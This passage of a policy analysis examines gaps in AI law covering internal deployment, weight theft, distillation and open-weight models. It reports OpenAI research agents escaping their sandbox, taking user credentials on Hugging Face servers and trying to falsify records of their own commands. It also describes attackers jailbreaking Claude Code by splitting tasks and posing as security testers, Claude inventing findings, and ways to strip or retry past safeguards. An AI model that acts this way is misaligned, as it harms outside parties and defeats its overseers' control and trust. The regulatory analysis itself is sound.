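Breaking into another company's servers may not be enough to bring internal research under the Act. In the text kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which could include what OpenAI's agents did on Hugging Face's production machines. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check compliance. This definition was written for planned trials and fits an accidental escape poorly, since OpenAI intended its agents to stay in the sandbox.

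The law might also apply because Recital 97's exclusion for internal processes ends where a model affects the rights of natural persons. Hugging Face is a company, not a natural person, but the agents also took credentials belonging to some of its users. OpenAI would therefore struggle to call the process purely internal. Even without that exclusion, the separate one for research models would still stand.

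If the Act applies only once an agent has harmed an outsider, the developer had no duty under it to isolate the test beforehand. The authorities could investigate and perhaps demand a report, but the Act could not have prevented the breach.

The AI Office may eventually have to decide whether the law covers AI used only inside the company that built it. It can now demand documents, run evaluations and request access to frontier models. The Next Web reported that the unit using these powers had 36 people.

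### California and New York

Two American states, California and New York, explicitly mention internal use in their AI laws. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the two laws treat internal use in nearly identical terms. They wrote in January 2026, before New York finalised its text in the spring, so some details of the comparison may have changed. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

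Both laws define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that stays in-house. Large developers have separate duties that cover internal use. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must review these assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every quarter they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

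Neither law explains what "extensively" means. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, the model's access to other systems or how much the company relies on its work. A research model that runs thousands of agents for one week might qualify on some of these measures but not others.

"Catastrophic risk" has a precise definition in SB 53. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of conduct:

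- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, carried out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The Hugging Face breach matched the last two descriptions but was far too small to be the type of disaster that SB 53 required OpenAI to plan for. The law's duty to report incidents is somewhat wider. It includes cases where a model, outside a test designed to elicit deception, deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own commands, so the breach arguably qualified as a reportable incident.

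The main differences that Kwon and Casper found between the two laws concern deadlines and the regulator's sources of information.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report where death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Registration of developers | None | With the Department of Financial Services, renewed every two years |
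| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None |

A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped much in July. OpenAI told the public within about two days of learning of its part in the breach, which was within even New York's limit. The delay came earlier, when staff saw an alarm but did not understand its importance, and a reporting deadline does not start until someone recognises that an incident has happened.

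### Three gaps in the laws on internal use

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws, the EU Act and a federal bill into three gaps. One is the gap in scope already seen in the European research exemptions and the word "extensively". Their analysis of the EU Act largely follows Pistillo's, so their agreement with him is not independent support.

Another gap is that companies assess a model at fixed points while the model keeps changing. Customers need stable versions of a product, but a company can alter an internal system whenever it likes. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that staff fine-tune every day between two reports. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer assesses an agent on 1 January and finds that it completes 10% of the tasks in a hacking test. Staff then retrain it daily on the company's own code, and each change adds half a percentage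 point, which nobody would call material. By 1 April, when the next summary is due, the agent completes 55% of the tasks, and the developer has told the state nothing for three months while following its own criteria throughout.

Both state laws require developers to state which changes to a model trigger a new disclosure, but each developer writes its own criteria. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the chapter on models, is somewhat better because it ties reassessment to events such as giving a model new tools or more computing power to run on. But the provider still decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety, and a long series of small changes might never reach that point. Even frequent reports can miss fast events such as the July breach, which was over within days.

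The remaining gap, and probably the most serious, is that regulators lack information. They can't ask for documents about a system if they don't know it exists. New York's register lists the large developers, but not the systems they run internally. The quarterly summaries describe internal risks, but the company writes them, and neither state requires the underlying test results or has a way to verify the company's claims. In the EU, a provider must provide a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For internal models, the regulator mostly sees a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

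Kwon and Casper's claim that internal deployment generates no outside signals is slightly too strong. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, though it saw only the final failure. Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the message boards or the alarm in June, which were the signs that mattered for preventing the attack.

These limits are defensible because developers have real trade secrets, employees are easier to supervise than anonymous customers, and a broad definition of internal use could burden ordinary experiments. Kwon and Casper accept that any fix would involve a trade-off. A law could apply to a system once the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This test describes the risk sensibly but is hard for an outsider to check. The law could instead set a limit on the total computing power that an internal model uses, which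 would be harder to evade but would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. They are more optimistic about secrecy, because regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already inspect confidential material without publishing it.

### Proposals at the federal level

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the US government far more information than either state can see. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). According to Kwon and Casper, the bill's weakness is enforcement. It prohibits developers from deploying a model without complying, but defines "deploy" as releasing it outside the developer's custody. A company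 could therefore ignore the department's requests and keep using its model internally without triggering the ban. The department would also need to know which companies to ask.

In September 2026, President Trump and leading technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. An auditor with enough access could check what companies tell California and New York about their internal models, but the accord is not legally binding, so no court can make a company grant that access.

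## What happens if a model's weights are stolen or copied?

A frontier model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in very large files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. A developer can follow every rule on internal use and still have them stolen by a hacker, a spy or one of its own staff.

### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids paying for the training, data and research that produced it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model, by contrast, cost less than a cent per thousand words at the time. The thief needs only computers to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture, which the files may reveal.

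A thief can also use the model without the developer's supervision. Customers normally use a closed model on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can block requests, keep records and close accounts. It can't do this when the model runs on a thief's machines. The thief may also be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", a way of removing a model's safety constraints. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted there, compares a model with public weights to a helper that people can take home and use however they want. Developers release open-weight models deliberately, but a thief who has a closed model's weights can use them just as freely.

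Once a model's weights are stolen, nobody can recall the copy, and deleting the original does not affect it. METR points out that a developer can end the risks of public access by taking a model offline, but the risk of theft remains as long as the developer still holds poorly secured weights.

Running a stolen model for many users takes a lot of hardware, so a state with data centres would gain more from it than a small gang. The thief also gets no later versions, so the copy would soon fall behind the newest models, though it could still do any harm it was capable of when it was stolen.

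### Why rules on uses miss the theft

Suppose the company selling the hiring program built it on a frontier developer's language model. The supermarket's duties as deployer do not protect the developer's servers. The software company must secure its own program, which helps protect the weights if it holds a copy, but that duty does not cover the developer's copies.

Copying a model's weights is not a listed use and does not place anything on the market. If the thief later used the model to rank job applicants for a European business, he would legally become a deployer, but he would be unlikely to meet a deployer's obligations.

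A legislature could require developers to guard their weights. That would be a model-level rule, or a company-level rule of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. It would bind the developer but not the thief. A later section covers prosecuting the thief.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report is the founding analysis of how to protect model weights. Its researchers interviewed about 30 specialists, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, and identified 38 methods of attack in nine families. Attackers can run unauthorised code, steal login credentials, break the access control system, or bypass it by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. They can also use attacks specific to AI, eavesdrop on isolated networks, enter buildings, compromise suppliers, or bribe and blackmail staff.

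Methods of stealing a model's weights range from using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device to a military takeover of the site where the weights are stored. RAND warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. For example, excellent encryption is little help if an employee with access takes a bribe.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

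| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
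| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

The SL4 hardware limit on how fast data can leave relies on the large size of frontier models. At one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

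RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore based on informed judgements that nobody has fully tested.

### How secure are the laboratories?

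Outsiders can't say with much confidence which level the leading laboratories meet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights from the research group FAR.AI, says this information is "not publicly stated anywhere" and can offer only an estimate. The speaker also mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. A laboratory that did so would fail one of RAND's measures for SL2.

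RAND's later companion report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers how to protect the ideas and methods behind AI models. It is more encouraging about the lower levels, where RAND says the measures match industry practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", a hedge that reflects how little outsiders have been able to check.

When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop most criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. That goal roughly matches SL3 with part of the insider threat left out. No outside inspection confirmed that the protections met it.

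SL5 is further off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only the first revision of a proposed standard, so specialists are still working out what a laboratory would have to build.

The breaches of July 2026 are indirect evidence of how secure the leading laboratories are. OpenAI's agents relied partly on exposed credentials, one of the methods on RAND's list. The comparison with a foreign spy is imperfect, because the agents started inside OpenAI's network and took access keys rather than weights. Still, OpenAI let the run continue after the June alarm, which is a poor sign for a company that may have to stop a patient intelligence service. A fair guess is that the leading laboratories are around SL2 or SL3.

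### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a leading laboratory and stealing a closed frontier model, but models have leaked. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had already shared its model with approved researchers, so that leak was more a breach of trust than a break-in.

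The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks by top state actors they knew of had never become public. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a developer may not know that its weights have been stolen.

Stealing a key that a business customer uses to reach an AI model gives the thief less than stealing the weights, because the model still runs on the developer's computers. The developer can cancel the key and keep its filters on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole such keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

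Algorithmic secrets, such as a better training method, help a rival build its own model but, unlike stolen weights, don't provide a finished one. RAND notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, through a method called distillation. To copy a model's skill at programming, for example, a company could send it 100,000 programming tasks, record the solutions and as much of the reasoning as it can extract, and then train its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student.

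Distillation is a normal way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

A distilled model learns only from the original model's outputs. If a filter blocks a question about weapons, the answer never reaches the distilled model's training data, whereas stolen weights contain everything the original learned. Anthropic nevertheless argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because whoever copies the model doesn't have to reproduce its refusals, and any general programming skill the copy learns is also useful to hackers.

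Restricting access seems to help prevent distillation. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Restricted access would not stop someone from stealing the weights.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000.

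Anthropic based the accusation on patterns in the traffic. The prompts were repetitive, came in very large numbers and focused on a few valuable skills, which looks more like collecting training data than ordinary use. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

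OpenAI had made similar claims about DeepSeek in a 12 February letter to a congressional committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reports that Anthropic told two senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April.

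The American government joined the accusations on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies already accused and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also described a grey market of "transfer stations", services that forward requests to American models and hide where the requests come from. Anthropic adds that these services often use fake identities and stolen payment cards, and that some resell their users' conversations as training data.

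China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry said that the claims had no basis in evidence or law, that distillation was a neutral method used worldwide, and that American developers had themselves distilled Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Computer Weekly notes that the accusers themselves face widespread accusations of training on other people's data without permission.

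The Chinese newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence. Anthropic gave numbers and described the traffic, so the objection goes too far if it means the accusers offered nothing specific. But Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The general claim that large-scale distillation took place seems well supported, but the details of who copied which model, and when, deserve more caution.

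### How much ability does distillation transfer?

Nobody has publicly shown how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, based partly on its "sheer scale". But the number of exchanges only measures how much data a company collected, and its model may have learned a lot or a little from that data. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the February total, but a model could in principle learn more from a small set of well-chosen examples than from a large repetitive one.

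EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* similarly says that nobody knows how much of the advanced ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. A convincing test would train the same model with and without the American outputs and compare the results. Only the accused companies could easily run this test on their own models.

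Distillation doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, which would be surprising if K3 were merely a weaker copy of either. Transformer reports that, in leaked comments, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly named a chip shortage as the main thing holding China back. Distillation can shorten the work, but a developer still needs a good base model and a great deal of computing power.

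Copying a model may be getting easier. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a flaw in an OpenAI process let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

Rules on products can address distillation somewhat better than theft. If a company distils a model and sells the result in Europe, the EU Act's chapter on models applies to it. The copying itself is still not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Fortune (2026) reports that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale either, which a later section discusses.

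### Legal duties to guard the weights

The law has a reason to get involved because the theft of a model's weights could harm people who have no stake in the company that made it. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect weights that cost so much to produce. But a developer weighing only its own losses might sensibly stop at SL3, even if the public would be safer with SL4, because the higher levels slow down research and the developer alone bears that burden.

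The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires providers of those with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (Article 55(1)(d)). Recital 115 mentions model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms and servers. A provider that kept such a model on an unprotected laptop would presumably break this rule, and the Commission could fine it.

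The Act does not specify which attackers an adequate defence must stop. The voluntary Code of Practice asks each developer to set its own security goal, which must cover insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the developer expects. Developers therefore have considerable freedom to decide how seriously to take foreign intelligence services. Some vagueness is sensible, since a law requiring SL5 today may require something nobody can build. But it also makes it hard to prove that a developer has violated the Act unless the failure is gross.

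The security duty may also start too late. Weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces a capable model, but the Act's exclusion for research models may last until release. If someone stole the weights before then, the developer could argue that the duty did not yet apply. Under Pistillo's reading of the Act, it would already apply to models in serious internal use, but no court has adopted that reading.

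Someone also has to check the defences. RAND studied how other dangerous industries enforce security standards and identified four foundations of a working system: capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The EU can impose fines, but its security requirement is loosely worded. Verification falls to the AI Office's small team, which would need rare expertise to judge whether a laboratory could withstand an attack by a state.

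California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer, but it lets them choose the level of protection. Its duty to report stolen weights applies only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for espionage that injured no one, this provision would not require the developer to report the theft, even if it knew about it. The legislature could fix this by removing the injury requirement, though developers can report only the thefts they discover.

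## Who can misuse AI without ever being bound by the rules?

Many people can misuse AI without stealing a model, and the EU AI Act deliberately leaves some of them out, including private individuals, armed forces and companies whose uses are not on its list. The Act legally covers many criminals and foreign groups but has no practical way to make them comply. A thief who runs a stolen model, for example, will probably ignore the Act's duties for deployers. Legislators could narrow most of the exemptions, but they have much less power over people who would not obey the rules anyway.

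### Companies with unlisted uses

The boundaries of Annex III can look arbitrary. *Scope and objectives*, the European Commission's set of answers about the Act, lists pricing for life and health insurance among the high-risk uses. An insurer that prices health policies with AI will therefore have high-risk duties from December 2027. The same insurer will have none of those duties when it prices car insurance with similar software, although data protection and insurance law still apply.

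This gap is the easiest to close because the Commission reviews the list every year and can update it. An insurer is also easy to find and has a compliance department, so it would presumably follow the rules once its use of AI was on the list.

### Private individuals

A man who uses a chatbot to work out where his former partner now lives is acting "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", which is an exception in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*. He does not have to keep logs, supervise the system or report anything. The exemption depends on why he uses AI, regardless of how much harm he could do.

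A fraudster who makes a living from scams is arguably acting professionally, which would make him a deployer. But he would still have hardly any duties, because writing scam messages is not a listed use.

The exemption is still sensible. It would be unreasonable to make everyone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem appoint a trained supervisor, and no authority could check whether they had. The Act leaves private users largely to the criminal law and puts its own duties on the companies that supply their AI systems.

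### Military and national security bodies

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) bases it on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and on the international law that governs defence. The EU therefore could not simply delete the exclusion, though each country could regulate its own agencies.

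The Act either bans police software that estimates a person's risk of committing a crime or classifies it as high-risk. An intelligence agency could use the same kind of software to rank residents as security threats without having any duties under the Act.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the agency shared its program with the police, the Act would apply to the police's use, and a system sold for both national security and policing is covered from the start. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog points out that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security in practice. The agencies with the most reason to blur the distinction also hold most of the evidence. The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties for that model even if an army is one of its customers.

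### Foreign states and the GTG-1002 campaign

The Act also applies to companies outside the EU. Article 2(1), in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, including providers "in a third country". But a European authority may not be able to find such a provider and make it pay a fine, and enforcing the rules against a foreign intelligence service is even harder.

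Anthropic accused a group it calls GTG-1002 of using its Claude models to spy on about 30 organisations (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

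The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks, which looked harmless in isolation. They also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. Claude then scanned the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the data by its intelligence value. A person approved the most important steps, perhaps four to six times per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

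Anthropic estimated from the speed, number and pattern of the requests that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work". In a shorter summary, it wrote 80 to 90% "of the campaign", which is a larger claim. People still picked the targets and built the framework, and those jobs probably mattered more than the hours they took would suggest.

Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. At the operation's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which human hackers could not have matched. (Anthropic first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) In the ten days after detection, Anthropic's investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and contacted victims and the authorities.

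Outside experts disputed the evidence and how autonomous the campaign was. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. He also called the techniques off-the-shelf. A consultant quoted in The Stack complained that Anthropic gave no hint of how it identified the group. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and doubted the 80 to 90% figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

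Anthropic's account supports some of this scepticism. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools. Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic is the only source for the attribution to China and the exact percentage. The company seems unlikely to have made up a story in which spies fooled its own product, though it did use the story to argue that defenders need AI as well.

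Duties on deployers would not have stopped GTG-1002, which lied about who it was and would not have reported itself. The national security exclusion, read literally, might even cover espionage by a foreign state. Anthropic could stop the group because it controlled access to the model, saw the requests and could close the accounts. A law that required such monitoring would be a rule for model developers. GTG-1002 was not an isolated case, since a later Anthropic misuse report from September 2026 covers 37 numbered groups, though they may not all be hackers.

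### When nobody can close the account

If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no company could have cut it off. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights has the same freedom as someone who steals them, including the chance to remove the model's safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models, in which DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task. The testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times, without removing the safeguards.

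Open models are also cheap. One long attack on a simulated company network cost AISI roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. AISI estimates that the same attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

The largest open-weight release so far came in July 2026. Moonshot, one of the Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fortune (2026) described it as narrowing the gap between Chinese and American models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that within days, demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computers and the company had stopped taking new subscriptions. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers that Moonshot could not.

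Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi-K3 model on 27 July. The 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering the model that day. The licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but the terms he quotes concern revenue and do not address misuse.

K3 is far too big for a laptop, so most amateurs would have to rent it from a host. The host can monitor its customers and ban them, much as Anthropic did. States and well-funded criminals with their own servers gain the most privacy, but amateurs may soon be able to run similarly capable models themselves. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

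Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the OpenAI breach. A critic in the article replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually express the gap as the time an open-weight model takes to catch up with the best closed one. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model has to score higher rather than just not significantly lower.

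| Measurement | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, tests of models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two groups use different tests, so the last two rows do not prove that the gap has widened again. Epoch AI also warns that its May figure could be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot prepare for, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

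The hacking results for July may also make open models look better than they are. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule, and K3 had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. K3 still finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

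A gap of a few months does not help much if the older ability was already dangerous. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far through the simulated network as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after it caught GTG-1002. A similar group could therefore plausibly have run a comparable campaign on its own servers by the summer of 2026. This is an inference from test scores, and a real target would be harder because the simulated network has no active defenders.

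### Would rules on models do any better?

Model-level rules are also hard to enforce against Moonshot, which is based in Beijing. California and New York would struggle to make it publish an honest safety framework, and the EU would find it harder to collect a fine from the company than to impose one.

The EU's rules may also miss some of these models because they use training compute to measure capability. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under that threshold. A model below the threshold counts as posing systemic risk only if the Commission decides to designate it. In the United States, the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models altogether, an omission MacCarthy (2026) criticizes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review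 Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

People can copy published weights freely, so the usual objection is that an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that most people would need a platform such as Hugging Face to download the model or a cloud company such as Amazon to run it, and American law can reach both. He compares this to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. He would also make safety testing a condition of selling in the American market and seek China's cooperation. According to Transformer, the Trump administration was considering sanctions against companies that distil American models. A later section covers such sanctions and chip controls.

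MacCarthy's answer works for ordinary businesses and casual offenders, who are unlikely to go looking for an outlawed model. It is much weaker against a group like GTG-1002, which needs only one copy and could run it on servers outside American control. A ban also can't recall copies people made before it began. China might well help suppress a model that threatened both it and the United States, but states seem less likely to enforce such a ban against their own spies.

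The objection is therefore strong against national rules for foreign open-weight models, though application-level rules share the weakness. It is weaker where regulators can reach the developer, and American companies that keep their weights private still make the most capable hacking models. Rules for those companies apply where new abilities first appear. Hospitals and other likely targets have time to fix their defences before an open model catches up, which now seems to take four to seven months.

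## Why are weapons uplift and offensive hacking missing from lists of high-risk uses?

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists neither hacking nor help with weapons. The closest entry is its second area, critical infrastructure. According to INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems (Article 6(2))*, this covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. A water company that lets AI control the pressure in its pipes will therefore have high-risk duties, but someone who uses AI to break into that company's control room won't.

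### A list of lawful products

Lists of high-risk uses omit weapons uplift and offensive hacking because high-risk rules govern how companies sell and use products that are risky but worthwhile. Nobody sells a bioweapon assistant, and if somebody did, the authorities would want to shut the business down rather than require technical documentation and six months of logs. Making such weapons is also already a crime, which a later section covers.

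The danger comes from an ability that a model sold for ordinary work already has. Suppose a university licenses a language model to help biology students in the laboratory. The model explains how to keep human cells alive in a dish and how to join pieces of DNA. A student working on gene therapy and a person trying to build a dangerous virus both need those skills. The product and its intended purpose are the same in both cases, so a list of purposes can't distinguish between the two users.

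A legislature could still try to name the misuse in a rule on products, as the Omnibus does for sexual images. But a similar clause for weapons would require someone to find out what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, which is most of what a model-level rule requires.

The models used for weapons uplift and offensive hacking are usually on the market, unlike OpenAI's research model or a stolen copy, so the Act's provider duties could in principle apply to them. But these uses are not on the Act's high-risk list, and the people who pursue them do not intend to obey the law. Logs might help investigators trace an attack afterwards, but that would do little to limit the harm if the attack caused an epidemic.

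### The risks named in the Code of Practice

The EU addresses weapons uplift and offensive hacking in its rules for models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the voluntary Code of Practice must always assess four risks: offensive hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each risk, a developer estimates the likelihood and severity and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits its chapter on these risks to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and expressly excludes AI systems, which Annex III covers. Developers that don't sign the Code still have their duties under the Act.

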